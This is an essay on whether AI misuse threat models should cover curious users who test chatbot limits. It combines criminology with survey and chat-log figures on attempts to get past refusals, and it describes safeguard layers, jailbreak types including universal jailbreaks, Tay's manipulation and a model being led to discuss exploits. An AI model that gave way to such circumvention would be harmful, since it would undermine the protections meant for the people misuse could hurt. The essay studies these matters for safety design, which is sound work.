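# Curious public users in the threat model for AI deployment

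## What does it mean to put curious users in a threat model?

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, what they want, what they can do, and which harms the design must prevent. AI developers write theirs mostly about people who intend serious damage. But many people who push against a new system's limits want to see what happens, amuse their friends, or get an answer the system has just declined to give. A curious user is an ordinary user who tests limits in this way, without a settled plan to cause harm. Developers have to decide how much to plan for such users as well as for the few determined attackers.

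Microsoft unveiled Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter, on a Wednesday in March 2016 and apologised for its offensive tweets that Friday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Within hours of launch, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was parroting racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own. A company spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", which describes the incident as an attack, an explanation Microsoft had some reason to prefer. But getting a chatbot to parrot a remark takes no skill, and someone who would not have been on a list of likely hackers could add to the result just as an organiser could, by joining in for ten minutes because it was funny.

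A threat model has to specify an actor, the actor's goal and resources, and a harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes how developers do this for cyberattacks. The developer usually begins with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. It then lists the steps an attacker would have to take, along with the tools and skills each step needs, and puts safeguards at the steps where help from an AI system would matter most. The actors range from novices to the well-resourced hacking groups that security specialists call advanced persistent threats.

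If a developer starts a threat model from a catastrophe, they will exclude anyone who could not plausibly cause one before asking how many such people there are. The four entries for a curious user would look odd beside the others. The actor is anyone with an account, the goal is amusement or an answer, and the resources are a few minutes and whatever tricks are circulating. The harm may be trivial in each case, and someone has to add it up over a very large number of cases.

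### Refusals, classifiers and jailbreaks

Developers stack several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the company's model Claude Fable 5, describes the usual layers. The first is training the model to decline certain requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal.

The second layer is the safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical deployment in which one classifier checks each request before it reaches the model, and a second checks the request and the answer together before the user sees anything. Both log what they block. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable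 model handles it instead.

Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and sometimes block harmless ones, and Anthropic sets them to err towards blocking. It uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that they block anyway, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate people. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal. So some of the people who run into a safeguard and are tempted to rephrase their request were not asking for anything dangerous.

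Account monitoring works over a longer period. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer suspends an account temporarily after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In egregious cases, staff review the record and report the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under a new name. These measures deter users by putting their accounts at risk, whereas a refusal only wastes a minute of their effort.

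A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI system to produce what its safeguards should block. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor one unblocks only requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with one method. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into one the system will answer as if it had no safeguards. The procedure must be automatic or trivially easy for a person to carry out. Universal jailbreaks are worrying because one person can do the hard work of discovery and everybody else can copy the result. As of its post on June 30, 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it also wrote that making any model fully proof against jailbreaks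 is probably impossible.

### Opportunistic and determined misuse

A developer cannot see whether a misuser is a harmless prankster or a bad person, but it can change how much effort and risk a request involves. It is therefore more useful to distinguish misusers by how they respond to such changes. Opportunistic misusers act because misuse is easy at that moment, and a modest increase in effort or risk would often stop them. Determined misusers have a fixed goal and keep trying after being blocked. Criminologists have sorted offenders into comparable types.

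Clymer and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form, though they built it for serious attackers only. They write the yearly risk from one route to harm as

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts in a year and $D$ the expected damage if one succeeds. The function $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds when the person puts in time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how much time different people are willing to put in. Safeguards act on $p$. Suppose a person makes $Q$ requests a day and getting past the safeguards for $r$ requests takes an extra $E(r)$ days. Then

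$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

which means that the same progress arrives later. Take a project that needs 30 requests at three a day, and safeguards that add 20 days of work spread evenly over it. Ten days become thirty. Someone whose patience runs out after two weeks now gets through 14 of the 30 requests and stops. Someone prepared to give it six months finishes 20 days late.

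In this sum, the two people differ only in the time they will spend. The labels therefore also depend on the size of the obstacle. A person who would persist through rewording a request, but not through an identity check, looks determined to a developer that relies on refusals alone and opportunistic to one that also bans accounts. The definition has to specify a *modest* rise in effort or risk because almost anybody would give up if the rise were large enough.

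The same person can also change over time. Imagine a man who asks a chatbot, half as a joke, how to get into his ex-partner's email. The system refuses and he drops it. A month later, after a quarrel over money, he comes back, tries a dozen phrasings, loses his account, opens another and pays a stranger for a method that works. His first attempt was opportunistic and his second was determined, and the developer could not have predicted the change from the first conversation. A determined user could also become opportunistic, since people lose interest.

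Clymer and colleagues' model does not let users' effort depend on how the AI responds. It fixes the time spent on each attempt and the number of attempts in a year. In the simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, they assume that its release does not change how often people try. If an easy first success draws some users further in, or a rude refusal provokes them, the model would tend to understate the risk. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, which seems fair.

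### Which actors do current documents name?

Threat models for AI deployment mostly name people who mean to do great harm. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, begins with individuals or groups who have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and who might build a known chemical or biological weapon with the model's help. It moves up through well-resourced teams with millions of dollars to groups backed by top-tier states, and it includes malicious insiders, up to the company's chief executive. The table doesn't list casual users, though the policy does use the word "opportunistic" to describe theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The policy covers only catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means harms like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic leaves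 other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers severe harms, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The actors it considers are malicious actors in general, small organisations, experts, and novices, whom it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* also covers severe harms. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising that framework, but OpenAI was still using the framework's cybersecurity threshold to classify a new model in its September 1 post, *Path to Astra*.

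Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, defines misuse risk as the risk that "threat actors" use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. These capabilities relate to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale harmful manipulation. In April 2026, version 3.1 added a lower tier for significant but not severe risks. This tier does not yet cover cyber misuse or manipulation, and Google handles lesser risks through its other responsibility practices.

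The word "novice" in these texts can mislead because it describes skill, and a novice may be entirely determined. The Frontier Model Forum found that company frameworks for cyber risk focus mostly on such low-skilled attackers. It also reported that there is no settled way to count cumulative help, where many novices together gain an advantage over defenders that none of them could gain alone. This is the closest the industry documents come to the problem of the curious user, but the novices they describe are still attackers.

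UK government guidance is looser about who the actor is. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent "users" from eliciting harmful information or actions, which covers everyone. However, the first step of the evaluation is for the developer to specify a threat actor and a scenario. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, choose a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and they don't count shorter efforts as attempts.

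They do still include ordinary users, but indirectly. After launch, they note, a much larger pool of people looks for ways past the safeguards, and people who "may not be misuse actors themselves" may find and share jailbreaks that a real attacker then uses. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a repair within one month would be in time. The three-month figure depends on the parameters they chose. Whatever the parameters, a curious user can matter to a threat model for catastrophic harm without wanting, or being able, to cause it.

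The European Union's AI Act comes closest to explicitly including casual users. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition requires neither malice nor skill, so it covers a user who is only playing. Providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing, must assess the risks of such misuse. Popularity alone does not place a general-purpose chatbot in that category, and the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models concern systemic risks, the subject of OpenAI's framework.

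### Testing a limit, getting the output, causing harm

Testing a limit, getting a forbidden output, and causing harm are three separate events, though arguments about casual misuse often wrongly treat them as one. A user tests a limit by sending a request to see whether it goes through, and gets a forbidden output if the safeguards fail. Harm means somebody ends up worse off, and for many outputs that takes further steps that a curious user doesn't want to take.

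Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks separates the second event from the third. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. If the first score is zero, the finding is rated "informational", however many people are sharing it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

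The scale has its own bias, because the first score mainly measures whether the output would speed up experts. Help that is useful only to beginners counts for less, and curious users are mostly beginners.

The second event alone can have large consequences, as it did with Fable 5. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic said that several weaker models could produce the same results and that the work was routine defensive security.

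With Tay, the second and third events coincided because the chatbot posted in public, so its offensive output did harm as soon as it appeared. Clymer and colleagues concede that their method is hard to apply where a small number of requests can do significant damage. A curious user may be able to cause that kind of harm in ten minutes, and a threat model that covers only people who spend at least two weeks trying leaves that user out.

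## Why do ordinary people break rules when it is easy?

Many people who would never burgle a house have taken stationery home from the office. For most of the twentieth century, criminologists explained offending by what was different about offenders, such as their childhoods or personalities. In the 1970s, a few began instead to study the settings in which offences happen. That work suits the problem of curious users fairly well, because a company that runs a chatbot knows almost nothing about its users' childhoods but controls much of the setting in which they type.

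### Offenders, targets and guardians

Cohen and Felson (1979) introduced routine activity theory in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* to explain changes in crime rates. They argued that most criminal acts require a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. They focused on these circumstances rather than on the offender's character.

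Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a short guide for the British Home Office, explain that a guardian is anybody whose presence would discourage the offence, usually someone such as a neighbour or a doorman rather than a police officer. Guardians often don't know that they are guarding anything. Felson and Clarke prefer "target" to "victim" because the victim may be somewhere else, as when a burglar takes a television while its owner is at work. A target's risk depends on its value to the offender, its weight, its visibility and how easily the offender can reach it.

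On this view, crime can rise without anybody becoming more wicked. Felson and Clarke argue that burglary grew in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s because more women took full-time paid jobs, which left more homes empty during the day, and because electronic goods became light enough to carry off. They report that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television set sold that year, though many other things also changed over those two decades.

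Later versions of the theory added more people who can intervene. In 1986 Felson added the handler, someone whose good opinion the offender wants to keep. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter on crime prevention, gives a disapproving mother as an example and notes that friends can have the opposite effect by egging somebody on. The criminologist John Eck then drew the theory as a triangle of offender, place and target, inside a second triangle of the people responsible for each. The handler restrains the offender, the place manager (such as a car-park attendant) looks after the place, and the guardian protects the target.

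The textbook chapter also loosens the original wording, because being a likely offender or a capable guardian is a matter of degree. In its version, a crime requires an offender who is likely enough, a target that is suitable enough and guardianship that is not credible enough to deter the offender. Credibility can matter more than capability. For example, dummy security cameras, which cannot record anything, have apparently deterred offenders at some times and places.

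### The theory applied to a chatbot

For example, a fifteen-year-old girl might ask a chatbot to write a letter in which her chemistry teacher confesses to fixing exam marks, because she thinks it would be funny to post it in the class group chat. She is the offender, and the target is the teacher's reputation. Her mother, in the next room, would be a handler if she could see the screen. The company that runs the chatbot is the place manager, since it sets the rules and can close the girl's account.

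The guardian is harder to find. Neither the teacher nor anyone who would stick up for him is present. A safety classifier comes closest, because it might block the letter. But guardians in this theory work by discouraging people, and the girl has never heard of the classifier, so it can't discourage her first attempt.

Routine activity theory also fits poorly because it gives the roles of place, tool and guardian to different people and things, while the chatbot can fill all three. The girl goes to it, it writes the letter, and it acts as the guardian if it refuses. Because the chatbot can talk, unlike a car park or a locked door, the girl can also argue with it when it refuses.

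The teacher is also alone with the system. The guardians Felson and Clarke describe are mostly people who happen to be nearby, and a private conversation has none. A shop's other customers give it some protection just by being there, but the company has to build whatever protection the teacher gets.

Finally, often neither a victim nor a target is present. In a burglary, the television's owner is absent, but the television is in the house. The teacher's reputation suffers only once the girl posts the letter and somebody believes it, and by then the useful guardians are classmates who say it is a fake. If she had only tried to make the chatbot swear at her, it would be hard to name a target other than the rule against swearing. Cohen and Felson's theory began with predatory crimes in which offender and target meet directly, and much of what curious users do is neither predatory nor direct.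 The theory is still a useful checklist of who could intervene and when, but it would be rash to expect it to predict rates of misuse.

### Changing the setting

Situational crime prevention developed separately at about the same time, in the Home Office's research unit. Its practitioners try to reduce crime by changing the immediate setting rather than the people. Ronald Clarke, its main architect, defines it as measures that target highly specific forms of crime and alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. These measures make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable "as judged by a wide range of offenders".

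*Situational measures and mechanisms* uses an example from shoplifting to show that few situational crime-prevention measures make a crime impossible. If a shop hangs its coat hangers in alternate directions, a thief can still take one jacket but can no longer grab twenty in a few seconds. Such measures work if enough people decide that the crime isn't worth the trouble.

This assumes that offenders weigh things up, though not very carefully. In Felson and Clarke's account, an offender briefly considers the most obvious benefits and risks and gives much less thought to eventual punishment. People also differ in how much they want the result, so a small increase in effort deters only those for whom the offence was barely worthwhile. The distinction between opportunistic and determined misuse also rests on how much people want the result.

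Offenders' beliefs about the setting matter as much as the facts. Gloria Laycock studied a scheme in three South Wales villages in which residents marked their property, amid door-to-door police visits and much press coverage. Burglary fell, and Laycock argued that the publicity caused the drop, because the marking had not increased the real risk to burglars.

An offence also has several stages, and a person can give up or fail at any of them. Derek Cornish, Clarke's co-author, divided joyriding into nine steps, from gathering tools to leaving the car park. The thief may forget a tool, or the car's driver may come back. The girl with the letter has to ask for it, get it, copy it, post it and have people believe it. The company controls only the first two or three of those steps.

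Clarke listed twelve techniques for situational crime prevention in the early 1990s and sixteen by 1997. Cornish and Clarke (2003) extended the list to twenty-five, in five groups of five, in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*.

| Family | Ordinary example | Effect on someone tempted to offend |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Steering-column locks on cars | Stealing the car takes tools and time |
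| Raise the risk | Drivers' identity cards in taxis | Passengers can report a driver by name |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags on clothes in shops | A stolen shirt ends up stained |
| Reduce provocations | Orderly taxi queues late at night | Nobody loses a cab to a queue-jumper |
| Remove excuses | Litter bins in parks | "There was nowhere to put it" is no longer true |

The last two families are the newest, and they fit less easily with the idea that offenders weigh pros and cons. Cornish and Clarke reconcile them with it by treating guilt as a drawback and arguing that someone with no anger to release gets less out of a fight. Other criminologists think that conscience and anger affect behaviour directly, without being weighed. If they are right, a measure that makes breaking a rule harder can also make people angry, and the anger may encourage the behaviour that the extra effort discourages.

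### Situations that supply the motive

The psychologist Richard Wortley made this criticism at length between 1996 and 2002. He argued that opportunity reduction assumes a person who already wants to offend or is at least wavering. But a situation can also make someone want to do something they would not otherwise have considered. Wortley called the features of a situation that do this "precipitators", and Cornish and Clarke summarise the four kinds he identified.

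Prompts, such as an open window or the sight of other people shoplifting, may give someone the idea of breaking a rule. Pressures come from other people, such as friends who all steal or a boss who wants the accounts falsified. Permissions ease the conscience by giving people a reason to think the act doesn't count, such as that everyone does it or that the shop is insured. Provocations make people angry or stressed, and Wortley's examples include crowding, noise, and equipment and services that fail.

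All four could easily apply to the girl that evening. She has seen a classmate's screenshot of a similar letter, and her friends are waiting for hers. Everyone will know it's a joke. The chatbot has also just refused to help with her chemistry homework because the question mentioned a toxic gas. We can't learn from criminology how often such things influence people's behaviour towards chatbots.

In Wortley's account, the precipitators come first, and the person considers costs and benefits only afterwards. A company could therefore intervene at either stage, by avoiding annoying her over the homework or by making the letter harder to get.

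He also warned that the two kinds of intervention can conflict. He used the term "hard controls" for locks, bolts, anti-robbery screens and dictatorial notices. These are visible and somewhat aggressive, so a committed offender may take them as a challenge and try harder, or may go elsewhere. He expected softer controls to cause less trouble because people hardly notice them. But he did not recommend soft controls everywhere, because an institution that worries too much about provoking people may fail to control them at all.

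A refusal looks like a hard control in this sense. It is visible and addressed to the person it blocks, sometimes with a short lecture. If Wortley is right, a curt refusal could make some people willing to spend more time getting past it. The risk formula of Clymer and colleagues leaves out this effect.

### Predators, mundane offenders and provoked offenders

In a chapter replying to Wortley, Cornish and Clarke concede that situations can tip people into offending and that some controls are counterproductive, but they doubt that this happens often enough to deserve as much weight as opportunity. To support this, they describe three ideal types of offender and ask which techniques would work on each.

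The *anti-social predator* arrives ready to offend, with few scruples and some skill, and looks at a setting mainly for clues about effort, risk and reward. So only the first three families of techniques have much chance of working. A sign saying that shoplifting is stealing will not make a predator put back a stolen coat. Cornish and Clarke think prevention should assume a predator unless there is a reason to assume another type of offender.

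The *mundane offender* is an ordinary, generally law-abiding person with a conscience and something to lose. Mundane offenders speed, inflate their expense claims, steal small things from work and "forget" to return library books. They choose offences that many people would excuse. These offences can still cause harm, and Cornish and Clarke's examples include drunk driving and improper sexual advances to colleagues.

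Unlike other offenders, mundane offenders are never quite committed to the offence. They need to feel that the act is excusable, so a reminder can stop them even at the last moment. The family of techniques suited to them is called "removing excuses" and includes clear rules, prods to the conscience and easy ways to comply. These can backfire, because Cornish and Clarke note that petty or unenforceable rules may strike even mundane offenders as a challenge. In saying so, they concede much of Wortley's warning.

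It is also unclear why reminders work. A roadside board that displays a driver's speed may shame the driver, or it may suggest that someone is monitoring speeds. Some mundane offenders may also seek out a lax setting rather than being tempted once they are in one. For example, a user might try several chatbots to find the one with the fewest rules.

Most curious users seem closest to Cornish and Clarke's mundane offender. Breaking a chatbot's usage rules is a highly ambiguous offence, and most people who do it presumably have jobs, consciences and no wish to see themselves as wrongdoers. Cornish and Clarke would object to calling them opportunistic, because all offenders, including predators, take opportunities. They add that mundane offenders can be persistent. Someone may fiddle their expenses every month for twenty years. But the term "opportunistic misuse" describes how easily a person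 would stop, and even that person might stop once their employer asked for receipts.

Cornish and Clarke also caution that crimes that look opportunistic may not be impulsive. An observer sees the act but not the decisions that came before it. A man who rides off on an unlocked bicycle may have decided long before to take the next one he saw. Chat logs have the same limitation, since a single odd request could be a whim or something the user has been thinking about for weeks. Cornish and Clarke say this often makes little practical difference to prevention, because the same changes in effort, risk and reward work on both impulsive and planned acts.

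Cornish and Clarke's *provoked offender* is their version of the person Wortley describes, who has no intention of offending until a situation creates one. They accept that a provocation can push someone who was already close to offending, but they mostly reject the stronger claim that the situation alone supplies the motive. They argue that people bring their own needs and sore points to a situation, so an insult that leads one man to fight may bore another.

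Cornish and Clarke list the conditions under which provocations and pressures matter most, including threats to life or to something central to a person's way of life, places that people cannot leave, repetition, and a last straw for someone who already has a motive. Much of what researchers know about such situations comes from Wortley's work on prisons, where most of these conditions hold at once. Cornish and Clarke therefore consider reducing provocations the right technique for prisons, but a more doubtful one for everyday settings that people can leave.

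Users can easily leave a chatbot conversation, so by this reasoning one irritating refusal should have little effect on somebody who had no interest in misuse. Refusals might matter more to a nurse whose legitimate questions about overdoses are refused every day, or to a user who was already half inclined to try misusing the chatbot. Either Wortley or his critics could be right about how many such users there are. Cornish and Clarke argue from plausibility, without counts, and admit that it is difficult to estimate how many people are precipitated into offending or how much crime they commit.

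They also focus on predators partly because predators commit serious crimes repeatedly, and because measures that work on predators usually work on everyone else. Developers whose threat models begin with determined attackers have set much the same priorities, which is sensible wherever ordinary people can do little damage by themselves.

None of this requires sorting individuals into types. Cornish and Clarke recommend planning prevention around an "unidentified offender", because a shop doesn't know who will walk in. An AI developer usually doesn't know who will use its system either.

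### Does opportunity cause crime?

All of these measures assume that opportunity helps to cause crime, so removing opportunities should reduce it. But if opportunity only determines when and where people offend, blocked offenders will go somewhere else, which criminologists call displacement. In a 2012 retrospective, *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, Clarke writes that he and his colleagues avoided the causal claim in 1976, partly for lack of evidence and partly out of what he calls timidity. By 1998 they had better evidence, and a Home Office official wanted a paper that would persuade the police, so he and Felson "simply decided to assert" the claim.

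The best evidence comes from changes made for reasons other than preventing crime, and the strongest case concerns suicide. In 1958 about half of the suicides in England and Wales involved domestic gas, which then contained carbon monoxide. The industry moved to cleaner gas because of cost, and by 1977 this method had almost disappeared. Total suicides fell from 5,298 to 3,944 a year, a drop of 26%. Clarke gives the fall as 35%, but that matches only the drop from the 1963 peak to the 1975 low. The yearly counts that Felson and Clarke print still support his main point. Between 1963 and 1975, annual suicides by gas fell by 2,345, while suicides by all other means rose by 324. Since people do not always find another way to do something as grave as suicide, it would be odd if they always found another way to commit a petty theft.

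The best example involving crime itself is motorcycle theft. West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines in 1980 for riding without a helmet. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse was then conspicuous, because they were unlikely to have a helmet with them. Thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose by about 6,000 over the same period, and bicycle thefts fell. One country's figures cannot rule out every other explanation, but motorcycle theft also fell in England and Wales, the Netherlands and India after helmet laws.

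Some of Clarke's other evidence is weaker. He and Pat Mayhew calculated that a car in a public car park was 11 times as likely to be stolen as one left for the same time in the owner's driveway, and 225 times as likely as one in the owner's garage. These differences may only show where thieves prefer to steal. Clarke has a similar reservation about an early study of vandalism on the upper decks of buses, but he regards the car theft figures as strong evidence of causation.

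A more basic objection is that the claim is a truism. Felson and Clarke invite this objection when they argue that opportunity is as much a "root cause" of crime as anything else, because no crime can occur without the physical opportunity to commit it. Their argument shows only that opportunity is necessary for crime, as oxygen is for arson, and not that it explains why people commit crimes.

Sutton develops the objection in a blog essay, *On why Opportunity Cannot be a Cause of Crime*. In routine activity theory, a crime requires the absence of a *capable* guardian, but nobody knows whether a guardian was capable of stopping a particular offender until the crime has succeeded or failed. The theory's three elements therefore describe a completed crime and cannot explain it. Sutton is right about that wording. A developer who responds to each successful jailbreak by saying that the safeguard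 was not capable enough has explained nothing. Replacing "capable" with "credible" helps a bit, because researchers can ask people beforehand what would deter them, but "credible enough" makes the explanation circular again.

The objection does not apply to a prediction about a specific change. Germany introduced its helmet fines before anyone knew what would happen to thefts, and thefts could have stayed the same. Sutton accepts that one version of the theory, that the mere presence of a person reduces crime, can be tested in this way, and proposes an experiment with life-size cardboard cut-outs. *Situational measures and mechanisms* similarly defends the theory as a whole, arguing that it can seem "banal, even tautologous" but is useful for explaining actual patterns of crime. To test the theory, an AI company would need to state in advance which safeguard should reduce which kind of request,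 and by roughly how much.

Clarke also makes the bolder claim that an abundance of easy opportunities can draw people with no prior disposition to crime into committing it. He adds that generally law-abiding people can slip into specific offences if they keep meeting easy chances to commit them, especially at work. The case for planning around curious users depends more heavily on this claim, but Clarke acknowledges that the evidence for it and his other claims needs to be stronger. The helmet figures provide little support for it, because the people who stopped stealing motorcycles may have been thieves already.

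In the 1920s, the American researchers Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins from puzzles. Most were dishonest some of the time, and only a few resisted every temptation. In a later experiment, researchers left stamped, addressed letters in the street, and passers-by were less likely to post the ones that contained money.

Clarke was reluctant to base a theory of crime on the schoolchildren because their transgressions were minor and took place in artificial settings. That objection is fair for burglary but has less force for people trying to make a chatbot say something rude.

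## How many users try to get past refusals, and why?

About a quarter of regular chatbot users in a British survey had tried to get a system to produce something it had refused. The survey is stronger evidence than most on the subject because it sampled a cross-section of the public. Other research has relied mainly on people who visited a research website or posted on a forum, who may be unusually keen on testing chatbots.

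### A survey of regular users in the UK

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) recruited respondents through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of those completed the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert then removed 137 people who failed a quality check, finished in less than half the usual time or said they didn't use chatbots after all. Of the remaining 906, 93% used ChatGPT.

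Many people may try to get past a refusal without thinking of it as jailbreaking, so the questionnaire did not use the word. The first question was whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer or to do a task. People who said yes were then asked whether they had ever tried to make it output something it had initially refused. Of the 834 people in the results, 351 recalled a refusal, and 231 said they had tried to get past one, 114 of them once and 117 more often. The questionnaire had no option between "once" and "frequently", so someone who had tried twice had no accurate answer to choose.

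These 231 people are 28% of the 834 who answered and about 25% of the full sample of 906. The 25% figure is more cautious because it treats the 72 people without a recorded answer as people who never tried. Grosse and Ebert give the share as "a fourth", 27%, 28% and "nearly a third", so citations of the survey may differ.

Of the 351 people who recalled a refusal, 66% had tried to get past one. Grosse and Ebert do not calculate this ratio, but developers should probably pay more attention to it. Most of the people who had never tried had never met a refusal. If the ratio held elsewhere, a system that refused more people would face more attempts, even if its users behaved no worse. The ratio may be too high, though, since people probably remember a refusal better if they argued with it.

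The question also covers a wide range of behaviour. A novelist who was refused a murder scene and asked again more politely would count, as would someone who pasted in a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon. Some of the refusals may not have been safety decisions, since 47 people said they recognised the refusal by an error message. One respondent wrote that the chatbot had misinterpreted the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour.

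### Motives, gender and experience in the survey

Respondents could choose one or more of three motives, or write in another. They chose the three almost equally often, with 129 selecting exploring the system's capabilities or boundaries, 121 fun or entertainment, and 120 obtaining the desired information. The first draft of the questionnaire offered only two motives, and volunteers who tested it suggested adding exploring boundaries. That became the most common choice, so the result depends on which motives were listed.

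Grosse and Ebert write that 191 people had a single motive, but this is inconsistent with their other figures. They report that 65 people ticked two motives and 38 ticked all three. For the totals above to be right, another 126 must have ticked just one. Adding the two people who gave other reasons brings the sum to exactly 231. On these figures, 45% of the people who had tried had mixed motives, so it would be a mistake to divide them into those who were playing and those who wanted an answer.

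The three motives also do not separate harmless users from dangerous ones. A nurse and a poisoner checking the same lethal dose would both tick "to obtain desired information".

In the sample, 168 of 520 men (32%) had tried to get past a refusal, about twice the rate among women (60 of 380, or 16%). Grosse and Ebert do not report whether men met more refusals or reacted to them differently. It is plausible that men met more refusals, because many more men than women in the sample used chatbots in their free time out of curiosity or for entertainment, and people who play with a chatbot probably run into its limits more often. Among those who had tried, the least common reason was entertainment for women and information for men, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

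The link with experience was less clear. People who rated themselves as more proficient with chatbots were more likely to have tried to get past refusals, but the newest and the longest-standing users had both tried more often than those in between, which is hard to explain by growing skill. Age made no statistically significant difference.

Grosse and Ebert then ran a regression to test whether each trait predicts the behaviour once the others are taken into account, and none did. This may be partly because some of the traits overlap, since people who are comfortable with technology in general also tend to be comfortable with chatbots. The survey gives developers no usable profile of the person who tries to get past a refusal, which is one more reason to follow Cornish and Clarke's advice and plan for an unidentified offender.

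### From the sample to the population

Multiplying the share of adults who used chatbots weekly by the share of those users who had tried gives a rough estimate for all UK adults:

$$0.357 \times 0.255 \approx 0.091$$

So about 9% of UK adults had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024. With the 28% figure, the estimate is just under 10%. Sampling error alone could move it by about a percentage point in either direction.

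The calculation treats everybody who used chatbots less than weekly as never having tried, which must make the estimate too low. It also assumes that the 260 weekly users who dropped out or whom Grosse and Ebert excluded behaved like the rest. But people who answer online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with computers than the average adult, which could make the estimate too high. We can't tell which error is larger, but "roughly a tenth of adults" seems a fair summary.

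That is a lot of people for a threat model to leave out. But the figure does not measure how many people misused a chatbot, because the questionnaire did not cover what they wanted, whether the refusal had been a mistake, or whether the attempt worked. A developer would need all three to estimate the harm. The question also covered attempts made at any time in the past, so it gives no rate per month or per thousand conversations. And although 601 of the 906 respondents used chatbots at work, the questions about refusals did not distinguish work from leisure, so nobody knows how many of these attempts were made on an employer's system.

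The figures are also more than two years old, and both factors in the multiplication have probably changed. Grosse and Ebert expected the share of adults who use chatbots weekly to keep rising. Refusals have changed too, and a launch with stricter classifiers, such as Fable 5's, gives more users refusals to argue with. The survey doesn't measure the size of these effects, so the 25% figure can't be applied to 2026 without adjustment.

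### What people type when nobody asks them about it

Logs of real conversations don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but companies with popular chatbots often don't release them. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to competitive concerns and the proprietary nature of the data. They therefore collected their own logs by offering free access to 25 models on a website, and published a million conversations held from April to August 2023. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) did much the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *WildChat*, releasing slightly more than a million conversations held from April 2023 through April 2024.

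Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first 15 weeks.

The resulting figures range from under 1% to over a quarter, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What counts | Share |
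|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Regular users who recalled trying to get past a refusal | 25–28% of people |
| Xu and colleagues | Conversations in which a classifier flagged more than 5% of messages | 26% of conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | User messages that at least one of two classifiers flagged as toxic | 10.5% of messages |
| Zheng and colleagues | Conversations in which a classifier flagged any message | 5.4% of conversations |
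| Zhao and colleagues | Internet addresses that sent one of seven well-known jailbreaks | At most 0.6% of addresses |

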